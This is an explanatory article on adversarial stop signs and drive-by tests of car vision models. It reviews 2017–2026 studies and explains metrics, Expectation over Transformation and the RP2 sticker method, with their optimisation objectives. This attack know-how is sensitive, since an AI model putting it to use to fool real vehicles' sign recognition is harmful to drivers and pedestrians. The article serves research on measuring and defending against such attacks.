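# Drive-by tests of adversarial stop signs and other road signs

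## How a drive-by test works and what it measures

An adversarial sign is a road sign carrying a printed pattern or stickers computed to make an image-recognition model misread or miss the sign. People still recognise it, though it may look vandalised. Researchers have made such signs since 2017, most often from stop signs, with cars in mind. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars find signs with cameras. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) that other sensors, such as lidar (a laser rangefinder), cannot make up for a camera's mistake about a sign.

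In a drive-by test, researchers set up the altered sign beside a road or in an empty car park, drive towards it with a camera running, and feed the video to a model. Each drive, called an approach, runs from the point where the system could first detect the sign until the car passes it. A single approach yields dozens or hundreds of frames, in which the sign grows from a speck to a good part of the picture, and the model may get some frames wrong and others right. Most published figures give the share of frames in which the attack worked. Even a high share does not establish that the car would have missed the sign over the whole approach.

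### Classifiers, detectors and two kinds of attack

The experiments target two kinds of model, classifiers and detectors. A classifier takes an image already cropped to the sign and always returns one label, so an attack on it has to produce a wrong label, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign. A detector takes the full scene, draws a box around each object it finds and labels each box. Detectors are harder to attack. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) explain why in *ShapeShifter* for Faster R-CNN, a widely used two-stage detector that proposes many overlapping regions that might hold an object, then labels each region separately. One stop sign can fall inside several of these regions at different sizes and proportions, and the adversarial pattern has to make the detector mislabel all of them.

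The pipeline in *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) falls between the two. A simple shape-finder looks for circles in the video frame, and a classifier labels whatever the shape-finder cuts out.

Detectors can be attacked in two ways that make no sense for a classifier alone, which Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) call hiding and appearing attacks in *Seeing isn't Believing*. A hiding attack stops the detector from finding a real sign. An appearing attack makes it report a sign that is not there, for instance in a poster that means nothing to a human driver. A stop sign detected as a speed limit sign is a bit of both, since the detector misses the real sign and reports one that is not there. Researchers also distinguish targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model outputs one particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong answer. The untargeted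 success rate for a given sign is therefore at least as high as the targeted rate.

In most of these experiments, the researchers had full access to the model they were attacking and used it to compute the pattern. To make the pattern work outdoors, they optimised it to increase the model's average error over many simulated views, in which the sign varied in size, tilt and brightness. The drive-by test checks whether the simulation was realistic enough for the pattern to work on the road.

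### From the sign to the score

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, set out a two-stage protocol that later work often followed. The first stage is a stationary test, with photographs taken from fixed distances and angles, and the second is the drive-by test.

The sign is either a real one with stickers on it or a full-size print. Sitawarin and colleagues printed theirs as posters 30 inches (76 cm) across and fixed them to a pole two metres up. Printing can also affect detection. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) drove towards printed stop signs, and their detector picked up all of them later than it picked up a real sign, even the prints with no attack pattern. The prints were smaller, blurrier and less reflective than the real sign.

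One reason to film a control sign, an unaltered sign under the same conditions, is that detectors also make mistakes on ordinary signs. Lu and colleagues stress the need to distinguish these natural errors from the effect of the pattern. Eykholt and colleagues filmed a clean stop sign in separate videos. Chen and colleagues put a purchased stop sign next to the altered one so that every frame held both, which gives a better comparison because light, speed and camera are the same for the two signs. But it still compares a real sign with a print, and given what Lu and colleagues saw, a clean print would have been a useful third sign. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) simulated the drive by moving a camera towards pictures pinned to a white wall. Its baseline was a video of an ordinary stop sign, and none of the six models it tested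 gave that sign the attacker's label.

The camera is usually an ordinary one: a phone on the windshield for Chen and colleagues, a GoPro behind it for Sitawarin and colleagues, a webcam for Lu and colleagues. Where it points matters more than its make, because real signs stand at the roadside and leave the frame before the car reaches them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, object that earlier researchers moved the camera straight at the sign and imitated other viewing angles by rotating the sign. In their own footage, the stop sign left the frame at about 4 metres. In the road test in *SLAP* (2020), which projected the pattern onto the sign, it did so at roughly 7 metres.

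Starting distances vary widely. Eykholt and colleagues began recording about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign, Chen and colleagues about 200 feet (61 m), and Sitawarin and colleagues around 25 m. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) started each run at about 50 m, which was farther away than the car could detect a clean sign. This is a sensible rule, because a test that starts within detection range leaves out the moments when the car would first have detected the sign.

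Drive-by tests are run at low speeds. Eykholt and colleagues drove at up to 20 mph, Chen and colleagues at 5 to 15 mph, and Sitawarin and colleagues at about 10 mph. Wang and colleagues ran their 2024 tests on a rooftop car park with a 5 mph limit. Roads with stop signs commonly have limits of 25 to 35 mph, and at those speeds the camera captures fewer frames of the sign, with more motion blur.

After the drive, the researchers choose which frames to score. Chen and colleagues scored every frame. Sitawarin and colleagues scored every fifth, to save processing and because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Eykholt and colleagues scored every tenth, reasoning that a car would not have the computing power to classify them all. When they tried every fifteenth, the success rate hardly changed.

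Researchers then run the model, normally on a computer after the drive. Lu and colleagues instead ran a detector live in the car, but the model's output didn't control the steering or brakes in any of these early tests. Researchers also have to choose the minimum confidence at which a detection counts. Chen and colleagues set it at 30%, below the software's default of 50%. This made it harder for the attack to succeed, because even a weak detection of the stop sign counted as a failure.

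### How large the sign is in the picture

Most of what happens to a pattern during an approach follows from one relation. In a pinhole camera, light from the sign passes through a single point and lands on the sensor, forming two triangles of the same shape, one outside the camera and one inside. The real size of the sign is to its distance as the size of its image is to the focal length:

s = fL / D

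Here *L* is the real width of the sign, *D* its distance, *f* the focal length in pixels, and *s* the width of the sign in the image, also in pixels. With a camera of *f* = 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.75 m wide appears about 12 pixels wide at 60 m, 25 pixels at 30 m, and 50 pixels at 15 m.

By the same relation, each pixel covers a patch of sign 6 cm wide at 60 m, 3 cm at 30 m and 1.5 cm at 15 m. The pixel records roughly the average colour of that patch. A pattern of centimetre-wide specks therefore looks like a slightly off-red surface until the car is quite close, while a sticker 10 cm across still spans more than three pixels at 30 m. Lu and colleagues found that the patterns they had computed to fool a detector, which were fine-grained, lost much of their effect when the camera moved back. The patterns they had computed to fool a classifier were coarser, and one type worked better at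 the greater of the two distances they tried.

Software can remove more detail, because many detectors shrink the whole frame before processing it. Halving the frame's width halves *f*. Sitawarin and colleagues use classifiers that take 32 by 32 pixel images, so each pixel covers at least 2.3 cm of a 0.75 m sign no matter how close the car gets. They note that resizing images to fit can blur the pattern or add artefacts.

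These effects don't generally favour either the attacker or the car. Distance blurs the fine detail of an adversarial pattern, but it also makes the sign itself harder to detect. Lu and colleagues found that their detector did poorly on signs that appeared small in the image, whether or not anyone had tampered with them.

### How many frames an approach yields

The number of frames is the duration of the approach multiplied by the camera's frame rate. The table gives this number for a 60 m approach at constant speed. Lu and colleagues recorded 2 frames a second, cameras on self-driving cars commonly record 20, and Chen and colleagues used 24.

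| Speed | Time for 60 m | 2 frames a second | 20 frames a second | 24 frames a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 mph | 16.8 s | 34 | 336 | 403 |
| 20 mph | 6.7 s | 13 | 134 | 161 |
| 30 mph | 4.5 s | 9 | 89 | 107 |

These figures are upper limits, because the sign leaves the picture over the last few metres. They fit the real tests by Chen and colleagues, whose three videos ran to 405, 445 and 367 frames, which works out at about 7 to 9 mph over 61 m.

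At constant speed the frames are evenly spaced along the road, and this has an awkward consequence for any average over them. Half of the frames from a 60 m approach come from beyond 30 m, when the sign in the example is under 25 pixels wide. Another quarter come from between 30 and 15 m. Only the last quarter show it larger than 50 pixels. The 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues puts this as a formula. If the car starts at distance *D*₀ and drives at speed *v* with a camera taking *η* frames a second, then by the time the sign is *s* pixels wide the camera has taken

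F = (D₀ − fL/s) · η/v

frames. Differentiating by *s* gives *ηfL*/(*vs*²), so the number of frames at a given image size falls with the square of that size. Most of the video shows a small, distant sign. A car that brakes for the stop sign will collect more frames close up than this suggests, but the formula is about right for one that has not detected the sign and keeps going.

### Counting frames and counting approaches

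The usual score is the per-frame success rate, the share of sampled frames in which the attack works. Eykholt and colleagues attach a condition to it. A frame counts only if the model gets the clean sign right from the same distance and angle:

per-frame success rate = (frames where the model reads the clean sign correctly and the altered sign wrongly) / (frames where the model reads the clean sign correctly)

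In a targeted attack, "wrongly" means that the sign gets the label the attacker chose, and in a hiding attack it means that the detector misses the sign.

Measurements in the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues show how much the condition can matter. The researchers filmed a clean stop sign and one altered with the method of Eykholt and colleagues, and ran the detector YOLO v2 on both in nine distance bands from 4 to 45 m. Averaged over the bands, the detector missed the altered sign 71% of the time and the clean sign about 66% of the time. It never found the clean sign beyond 20 m, so nearly all of the attack's apparent success came from the detector's inability to detect a stop sign at that range.

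The condition is easy to apply in a stationary test because the researcher can photograph both signs from the same spot, but two separate drives never produce frames from exactly the same positions. This mattered little for Eykholt and colleagues, because their classifier labelled every sampled frame of the clean sign correctly, so the condition excluded no frames. Filming both signs in the same frame mostly avoids the problem.

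Other researchers use different denominators. Zhao and colleagues divide by all the frames in the video and report the detector's performance on the clean sign separately. Sitawarin and colleagues divide by only the frames in which their pipeline detected a sign, so a frame with no detection doesn't affect the result. Percentages from different papers therefore can't be compared directly, even when the drives were similar.

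The other measure counts whole-approach misses, which are approaches in which the system never registers the sign in time to act on it. A car needs room to brake, so recognising a stop sign only from 5 m away is too late to help the people at the junction. In the simulation in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a car stopped properly at a clean stop sign. With altered signs, its detection got worse, and it braked late and ran past the sign.

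An invented example shows how much the two measures can differ. Suppose the researchers sample ten frames on each drive, one every 6 m from 60 m to 6 m away from the sign, and the model reads a clean sign correctly in all ten. Suppose also that the car must register the sign from at least 30 m away to stop comfortably, and that one correct frame is enough to register it.

- On drive A the attack works in the first six frames, from 60 m to 30 m, and fails in the last four. The per-frame success rate is 60%. The car registers the sign at 24 m, too late, so this is a whole-approach miss.
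- On drive B the attack works in every frame except the one at 48 m. The per-frame success rate is 90%. The car has registered the sign with plenty of room and stops.

The attack with the higher per-frame success rate failed to make the car miss the sign. Nobody can infer the per-frame rate from the outcome either. Under these assumptions, the rate could be anywhere from 60% to 100% if the car misses the sign, and anywhere from 0% to 90% if it stops. The outcome depends on which frames the attack succeeds in, which an average does not show.

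The result also depends on the car's rule for registering a sign. A hiding attack is hardest if one correct frame is enough. Lu and colleagues propose a rolling majority vote over recent frames, and Eykholt and colleagues expect that a real car would use some voting of this kind. If the car in the example needs two correct frames out of the latest three, the single correct frame on drive B is not enough, so drive B also becomes a miss, although the per-frame rate is still 90%. Trackers, which keep an object for a short time after the detector loses it, also change the outcome, as does sign memory, which keeps a detected sign until the car passes the sign's position.

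Unlike a hiding attack, an appearing attack may succeed with a low per-frame rate if the car acts on single frames, because one false detection is enough to make the car respond to a sign that does not exist. If the car uses a majority vote over several frames, the false sign must be detected in most of them.

The number of frames also overstates the sample size. At 8 mph and 24 frames a second, the car moves about 15 cm between frames, so 400 frames are nowhere near 400 independent trials. Each approach is one trial of whether the car misses the sign. Eykholt and colleagues recorded two videos for a drive-by test, and Sitawarin and colleagues averaged three runs. Those tests have enough frames to calculate a per-frame rate, but very few approaches from which to estimate how often a car would drive past the sign without registering it.

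## July 2017: printed stop signs filmed from a windshield

Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth of the University of Illinois started the dispute over adversarial stop signs with *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, which they posted in July 2017. They printed stop signs with patterns meant to fool a detector, drove towards them, and found that the detector nearly always recognised the signs anyway. They concluded that a moving car has some natural protection, because it sees a sign from many distances and angles, and a pattern that works from one will probably fail from the others. Within a week, a researcher at OpenAI printed pictures that kept fooling a classifier as the camera moved.

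### Patterns computed for a single view

An attacker makes an adversarial pattern by taking a picture that the model classifies correctly and searching for a change to the pixels that makes the model wrong. Lu and colleagues used three standard methods. The fast sign method calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel by the same amount in that direction, in a single step. The iterative method takes many smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each one. The third method uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine, to search for a very small change that still produces a wrong label.

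All three methods work on one digital image at a time. They don't account for changes in distance or viewing angle, or for how a printer and a camera alter the colours. The experiment therefore tested whether patterns made without allowing for these changes would still work on the road.

There was some reason to think printed adversarial patterns might work on road signs. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. Many of the patterns still fooled it, even though they hadn't been adapted for printing. But the researchers held the phone roughly square to the page, and their software straightened each photograph and cropped every picture back to its original size. They hadn't tested patterns photographed from far away or at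 an angle, which Lu and colleagues set out to do.

### Printed photographs at 0.5 and 1.5 metres

Before driving anywhere, Lu and colleagues printed photographs of stop signs, clean and altered, and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. They then ran YOLO on the results. YOLO is a fast detector that divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and labels for all the cells in one pass. For the iterative attack, it found the stop sign in these shares of the prints:

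| Distance | Clean prints | Altered prints | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 m | 65% | 29% | 36 points |
| 1.5 m | 28% | 27% | 1 point |

At half a metre the pattern hid more than half of the signs that YOLO could otherwise find. At a metre and a half it made almost no difference. Lu and colleagues took this as evidence that distance destroys the pattern's effect, and they measured the loss with a quantity that Kurakin and colleagues had introduced, the destruction rate. It is the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after some transformation, such as printing and photographing them:

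destruction rate = (images the model reads correctly when clean, wrongly when altered, and correctly again after the altered version goes through the transformation) / (images the model reads correctly when clean and wrongly when altered)

A destruction rate of 0% means every pattern survived, and 100% means none did. In the phone experiment, using randomly chosen pictures and the largest pixel changes they allowed, Kurakin and colleagues measured rates of 12.5% for the fast method, 40% for a basic iterative method, and 72% for an iterative method that aimed at the model's least likely label. They suggest that iterative methods produce subtler patterns, which break more easily because they depend on exact pixel values. Lu and colleagues report rates that were high in most cases and rose with distance.

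The 1.5 m comparison has a poor clean baseline. YOLO missed 72% of the clean prints at that distance, so for most prints there was no detection for the pattern to prevent. The figure for the altered prints hardly changed between the two distances, from 29% to 27%, while the clean prints became much harder to detect.

This leaves two explanations. The pattern may have blurred away at 1.5 m, as Lu and colleagues believed. Or a bit over a quarter of the prints may have shown a sign so large and clear that YOLO detected it at 0.5 m despite the pattern. If those were also the prints in which YOLO could still detect the sign at 1.5 m, with or without the pattern, the table would look the same even if the pattern had lost none of its strength. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to take the prints in which YOLO detected the sign at 1.5 m without the pattern and check whether the pattern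 had hidden the sign in those same prints at 0.5 m.

The destruction rate doesn't remove the problem. Kurakin and colleagues apply its conditions to the digital images before printing, so a sign that the detector misses because it is too small would count as a surviving attack. Calculated that way, the rate for the iterative attack could hardly have risen with distance, since YOLO found slightly fewer altered prints at 1.5 m than at 0.5 m. If the calculation includes only prints whose clean version YOLO found at the same distance, the rate rises from 29/65 (45%) to 27/28 (96%), assuming that YOLO also found the clean version of every altered print it found. But the 96% figure covers fewer than half as many prints as the 45% figure, and probably the ones that were easiest to detect.

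In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) account for natural failures by reporting an "attack gain", which is the attack's success rate minus the model's failure rate on the same views without the pattern. For the iterative attack, this gives the 36 points and 1 point in the table. This avoids crediting the attack with the detector's own misses, but it can't show what the pattern would have done to signs the detector would have missed anyway.

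### The drive

For the road test, Lu and colleagues printed two stop signs and their altered versions, eight images in all, on two posters measuring 34 by 44 inches (86 by 112 cm). They had computed these patterns against the detector. They printed one more sign and its altered versions on two more posters, cut out all the prints, and attached them one at a time to a real stop sign. A Logitech webcam on the windshield of a Lincoln MKZ recorded 2 frames a second, and a computer in the car ran YOLO on them live. The team drove towards the sign "several times" with different prints.

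YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one video it labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. Lu and colleagues attribute the mislabelling to low resolution and the detector's natural errors. They write that the altered and clean prints otherwise gave similar results.

The paper doesn't report the car's speed, the number of approaches or the total number of frames, so readers can't calculate a per-frame success rate. It describes no approach in which a sign went undetected throughout, but the sample was small. If an altered sign had a one-in-four chance of going undetected for a whole approach, a test of ten approaches would still include no such miss about one time in eighteen.

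The frame rate also limits what the drive could have revealed. At 2 frames a second, a car going 20 mph covers about 4.5 m between frames. Lu and colleagues expected each pattern to work only within a limited range of distances, and a range narrower than 4.5 m could fall entirely between two frames. Two wrong frames are also a notable share of the total, because the approach from 60 m yields only 13 frames at that speed. A video camera running at 20 frames a second might have recorded ten or more wrong frames over the same stretch.

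The prints were also small. The first two posters held four signs each, so none of those signs can have been much wider than 17 inches (43 cm), while a standard American stop sign is 30 inches (76 cm) across. A 17-inch print looks as large from 17 m as a standard sign does from 30 m, so the camera saw the pattern in less detail than it would on a full-size sign. Lu and colleagues attribute the result partly to the sign leaving the picture before the camera was close enough to resolve the pattern.

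That explanation is plausible. If the patterns were too fine for the webcam to resolve, the drive showed that fine patterns fail at driving distances but provided little evidence about coarse ones, such as the classifier pattern that had worked better from the greater distance in the printed-photo test.

In a smaller laboratory experiment on viewing angle, Lu and colleagues moved a camera around a clean print and one altered with the fast sign method. At one angle, from about 20 cm away, YOLO consistently labelled the altered print a toilet but still recognised the clean one. They considered this preliminary evidence that a pattern's effect may depend on angle as well as distance, and said it still needed a proper test.

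### The majority-vote argument

Lu and colleagues admit that an altered sign will sometimes fool the detector, but they argue that this won't matter to a car because each pattern works only from some distances and angles. A car approaching the sign views it from many distances and angles, so they expect most of its frames to be correct. If the control system takes a rolling majority vote over recent frames, the result will then be correct too. They add that attacks are weaker from far away, so the vote should begin with a run of correct frames as soon as the sign comes within detection range.

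This protection comes from the car's changing view of the sign, not from its speed. A car moving at walking pace gets the same range of views as one doing 30 mph. Going faster reduces the number of frames from every stretch of road, so the frames with right and wrong answers decrease in about the same proportion. A car stopped at a distance where the sign is misread would keep getting the same wrong answer, however many frames it included in the vote. Motion blur might add some protection at higher speeds, but Lu and colleagues don't claim this and didn't test for it.

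While an approaching car still has time to stop comfortably, its camera mostly captures the same view of the sign at different sizes, because distance affects the image far more than angle does. If the sign stands 4 m to the side of the camera's path, it appears about 4 degrees off centre from 60 m away and 8 degrees off from 30 m. The angle reaches 22 degrees only at 10 m, by which point a car at ordinary speed should already be braking.

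Later measurements support the premise that patterns weaken with distance, though none of these involved a drive:

- *AdvScene* includes photographs of seven objects, three of them road signs, with printed patterns attached. Viewed nearly head-on, the patterns produced the attacker's chosen label in 63% of photographs taken from under 1 m, 61% from 1 to 3 m, and 25% from beyond 3 m.
- *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) filmed a printed pattern with a phone. The detector's average precision, a combined score for finding objects and placing the boxes correctly, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 m. Since the score went up, the pattern must have lost more by distance than the detector did.
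- *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) used life-size cut-outs of people. The patterns' effect tended to shrink as the camera moved back, but the detector also found fewer of the cut-outs that carried no pattern, which is the baseline problem of 2017 over again.

The voting rule needs more care than the 2017 paper gives it. Suppose a pattern fools the classifier only between 20 m and 14 m from the sign, and a car traveling at 20 mph votes over its last five frames. At 2 frames a second, five frames span 18 m of road, so at most two of them fall within those 6 m and the vote is always right. At 20 frames a second, five frames span less than 2 m. About 13 frames fall within the 6 m, and the vote is wrong for most of that distance. The vote stays correct throughout only if its window covers enough road, but a window that long also delays when the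 car first accepts a sign.

The value of the early frames also depends on whether the car remembers a sign after a correct vote. In this example, the car registers the sign beyond 20 m, but the vote turns against the sign at about 19 m. The early frames are decisive if the car still remembers the sign at that point, and of little use if it forgets. Lu and colleagues don't discuss this, but the production cars that Wang and colleagues tested years later did have sign memory, which makes the early frames even more valuable than the argument implies.

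Voting across frames still works only if the errors are confined to part of the approach, because if most frames are misread, the vote discards the correct ones. Lu and colleagues recognized this and asked whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

They also had doubts about the strength of their attack. For each image, YOLO outputs the positions of boxes, its confidence that each box holds an object, and its confidence in every possible label. The attack tried to disturb all of these numbers, although only the ones for the stop sign matter. They concede that much of the disturbance was therefore aimed at irrelevant numbers, which may have made the patterns weaker than they could have been, and they planned to target only the stop-sign confidence in future. However,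 they had already allowed much larger pixel changes than usual, and smaller changes did even worse in the physical world. The drive is decent evidence that these particular patterns were harmless, but it doesn't justify the title's advice not to worry.

### OpenAI's reply

Other researchers objected quickly. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2016 phone experiment, said in Quartz's *Instead of hacking self driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world they see* that the results showed the patterns clearly interfering with the detector. Nicolas Papernot, then at Pennsylvania State University, expected a more sophisticated attacker to compute a pattern for several angles from the start. Forsyth told Quartz that his group had examined a small question, whether straightforward adversarial examples would work on self-driving cars, and that the correct conclusion was "more research is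 needed".

OpenAI replied on 17 July with a post by Athalye (2017), *Robust adversarial inputs*. Athalye agreed with Lu and colleagues about ordinary patterns. Athalye had altered a picture of a cat so that Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, labelled it a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by a factor of just 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". A sign 30 m away appears to grow by that factor when a car moves 6 cm closer.

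But this fragility came from the way the patterns were computed, and Athalye changed the computation. An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered picture *x′* that makes the model assign a high probability to the attacker's label *y*, for that one picture. The new attack considers a whole range of transformations *T*, such as changes of size, rotations, shifts and added noise, and looks for a picture that works well on average over all of them. The method became known as Expectation over Transformation, or EOT. Its objective is to choose *x′* so as to

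maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))], with E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

where *t* is a transformation drawn at random from *T*, E is the average over those draws, and P is the probability the model gives to the label *y*. The condition on the right keeps the altered picture close to the original *x*. Here *d* measures how different the two look after the same transformation, and *ε* is the largest average difference the attacker allows. In practice the computer draws a batch of random transformations at each step, works out how to change the picture to raise the average over the batch, makes a small change and repeats.

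Because of the logarithm, the method heavily penalises a pattern that fails badly at any one distance as the car approaches, though large enough gains at other distances can still outweigh some failures. Suppose one pattern gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.9 from one distance and 0.1 from another, while a second pattern gives 0.5 from both. The average probability is the same, but the average natural logarithm is about −1.20 for the first and −0.69 for the second, so the method ranks the second higher.

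The choice of *T* matters at least as much, because the method guarantees nothing for views outside it. The attacker also has to decide how often to draw each view within *T*. With the camera from the earlier example, a stop sign grows from 12.5 pixels wide at 60 m to 25 at 30 m and 50 at 15 m. If the attacker draws sizes evenly between 12.5 and 50 pixels, only a third of the draws fall below 25 pixels. But a car driving from 60 m to 15 m at constant speed records two thirds of its frames in that range. A pattern could therefore do well on the attacker's average but badly on the early frames, which a car needs for stopping.

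Athalye first calculated the pattern using only random changes in size, then added rotations, shifts and noise. A printed picture of a kitten was still mislabeled "monitor" or "desktop computer" as the camera moved nearer, farther and around it. This was a counterexample to the general form of the 2017 argument. Changes in distance and angle do not by themselves defeat an adversarial pattern, because an attacker can include them in the calculation.

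In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang later measured the effect of EOT by placing patterns computed with and without it in three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes and moving a virtual camera around them. Without EOT, the patterns worked almost exclusively near the view for which they had been computed. Strong EOT considerably widened the range of distances and angles at which they worked, but strengthening it further brought no consistent gain. Nearly all the benefit came from simulating changes in size, position and perspective. Patterns trained only on blur, noise and image compression did hardly better than those made without EOT. The patterns Lu and colleagues tested on the road were also made without EOT, so it is about what one would now expect that they failed there.

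The kitten test, however, was very different from a drive-by test of a road sign. Inception is a classifier, so it didn't have to find the kitten in a street scene first. No car was involved, and the pictures didn't have to work from 60 m away. The alteration could also be conspicuous. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) noted in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* that the kitten picture built to withstand only changes of size had slightly blurred fur that few people would notice, while the one built to withstand rotation as well had obviously been tampered with.

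The range of distances was narrow too. In the fuller experiments that followed, Athalye and co-workers designed flat images to work at 0.9 to 1.4 times their original size, a factor of about 1.6. They also made solid objects, including a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from many angles, but for these the simulated camera distance varied by a factor of only 1.2. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, describe such objects as fooling classifiers from "a roughly fixed distance". A stop sign grows more than eightfold in the picture as a camera approaches from 60 m to 7 m. By the end of July, Eykholt and colleagues had put stickers on stop signs and filmed them from a moving car.

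## The sticker-covered stop signs that fooled classifiers in drive-by videos

Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, a group at four American universities, responded to Lu and colleagues in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017). They covered one stop sign with a printed poster and put black and white stickers on another, and a classifier classified both as "speed limit 45" in every photograph. The July version of the paper had only photographs from fixed positions. A revision that September added results from a moving car.

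Eykholt and colleagues are the same group that wrote the 2017 versions, which list the names alphabetically. The group changed the order when it published the paper in 2018 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. The July version presents the result as evidence against Lu and colleagues. The 2018 version is more careful, noting that they had attacked a detector, while the new signs fooled classifiers.

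The researchers fooled a classifier that they had trained themselves, and no car acted on its output. Some press coverage overstated this result. Autoblog (2017), for example, reported in August that the researchers had "figured out how to hack self-driving cars".

### What RP2 optimises for

The group called its method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. Like Athalye's EOT, it searches for one pattern that works well on average over many views. EOT simulated all of its views, but Eykholt and colleagues worried that simulation would miss some effects of real light and cameras, so they photographed real signs from different distances and angles and in different light. They then added simulated changes in cropping, brightness and shape. They used 34 photographs for the poster.

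The method looks for the change *δ* to the sign's pixels that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[J(f(x + A(M·δ)), y)]

The last term matters most. Here *x* is one of the photographs, *f* is the classifier, *y* is the label the attacker wants, and *J* measures how far the classifier's answer is from that label. E is the average over all the photographs and simulated changes. *A* lines the pattern up with the sign in each picture, so the pattern tilts if the sign is tilted.

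*M* is the mask, a grid of ones and zeros that marks where the image can be changed. Earlier methods altered the whole image, including the background, which an attacker on a real road can't repaint. The mask keeps the pattern on the sign and can also shape it like graffiti. The first term penalises large changes, and *λ* sets the size of that penalty.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer can't match. For each colour in the pattern, the method multiplies together the differences between that colour and every colour the printer can produce. If the printer can produce the colour exactly, one of the differences is zero, so the product is zero and the colour adds nothing to the penalty.

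The group made three patterns for stop signs. The "subtle" poster covered the whole sign with a faint pattern. One set of stickers spelled "LOVE HATE" in graffiti style, and the other, which the group called abstract art, consisted of two black and two white rectangles. The group placed the rectangles where an earlier run of the optimisation had shown the classifier to be most sensitive, and suspected that the lettering worked less well because it missed those areas.

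After early trials, Evtimov and colleagues manually adjusted the size and material of the stickers to suit the camera, and they say these changes contributed to the success rates they report.

### Fifteen fixed positions

The group found no public classifier for American road signs, so it trained one. LISA-CNN recognizes 17 common signs, drawn from an American data set called LISA, and classifies 91% of its test images correctly. The group trained a second classifier, GTSRB-CNN, on a German data set after replacing the stop signs with American ones. It classified 95.7% of its test images correctly, and 99.4% of the group's own 181 photographs of stop signs.

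For the stationary test, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) away. At 5 feet they stood up to 60 degrees to the side, and at 25 feet or more they stood directly in front. The table shows the targeted success rates for this test and for the drives.

| Pattern | Classifier | Fixed positions | Frames from the drives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
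| Poster | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Art stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
| Art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 (66.7%) | no drive reported |

The graffiti stickers look like the weakest of the four because they failed in five photographs, all taken from 10 feet or closer. From 15 feet outwards, LISA-CNN classified the sign as "speed limit 45" in all seven photographs. Eight of the 15 positions lie within 10 feet of the sign, which is only 4% of a 250-foot approach. The stationary score therefore gives most weight to distances at which a car has little time left to correct a misclassification.

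Evtimov and colleagues put the minimum stopping distance from 30 mph at about 45 feet, but they took their farthest stationary photograph from 40 feet. The whole stationary test therefore covers distances at which a car at that speed would be too close to stop before the sign. Whether the car would stop in time depends on how the classifier labels the sign from farther away, which only the drive-by tests could show.

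### The drives

The group mounted a phone on a car and drove 250 feet (76 m) along a straight track to the sign, which a team member held up in a mostly empty car park. The car's speed ranged from 0 to 20 mph. The researchers cropped the sign out of every tenth frame by hand, a step critics soon questioned, and gave the crop to the classifier. They recorded two videos of each altered sign and two of a clean one. The classifier read the clean sign correctly throughout.

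The art stickers fooled LISA-CNN less often from the car than from the fixed positions because of frames taken very close to the sign. Evtimov and colleagues found that both LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN recognised the stop sign only within about 5 feet. They had computed the patterns for greater distances, and they argue that a car that close to the sign has no time left to correct its mistake.

The 84.8% figure therefore depends partly on how fast the car was moving. At 20 mph and 30 frames a second, a usual rate for a phone, a car travels about 3 m between one sampled frame and the next, ten frames later. At that speed, each video would have at most one sampled frame within 5 feet (1.5 m) of the sign. The two videos had five in total, so the car must have been moving very slowly by then. If it had stayed at 20 mph, the same stickers would probably have had a success rate above 95%, even though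 the images at any given distance would have been the same.

GTSRB-CNN shows the opposite pattern, as the attack succeeded more often from the car than from the fixed positions. The attack's three failures in the stationary test all came from positions 15 to 45 degrees to the side, and the classifier gave the attacker's label, "speed limit 80", in all seven photographs from straight ahead. A car on a straight track gets few side views of a sign until the very end. This car got fewer than most, because a sign that is still in the picture at 5 feet must stand almost directly in front of the camera.

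The results for the altered signs may not cover the full 250-foot (76 m) approach. Two drives of that length at no more than 20 mph take at least 17 seconds in total. At 30 frames a second, that would give 51 or more sampled frames, but the counts for the altered signs are between 32 and 37. Either the phone recorded fewer frames per second, or the group left out part of the approach, perhaps the part where the sign was too small to crop.

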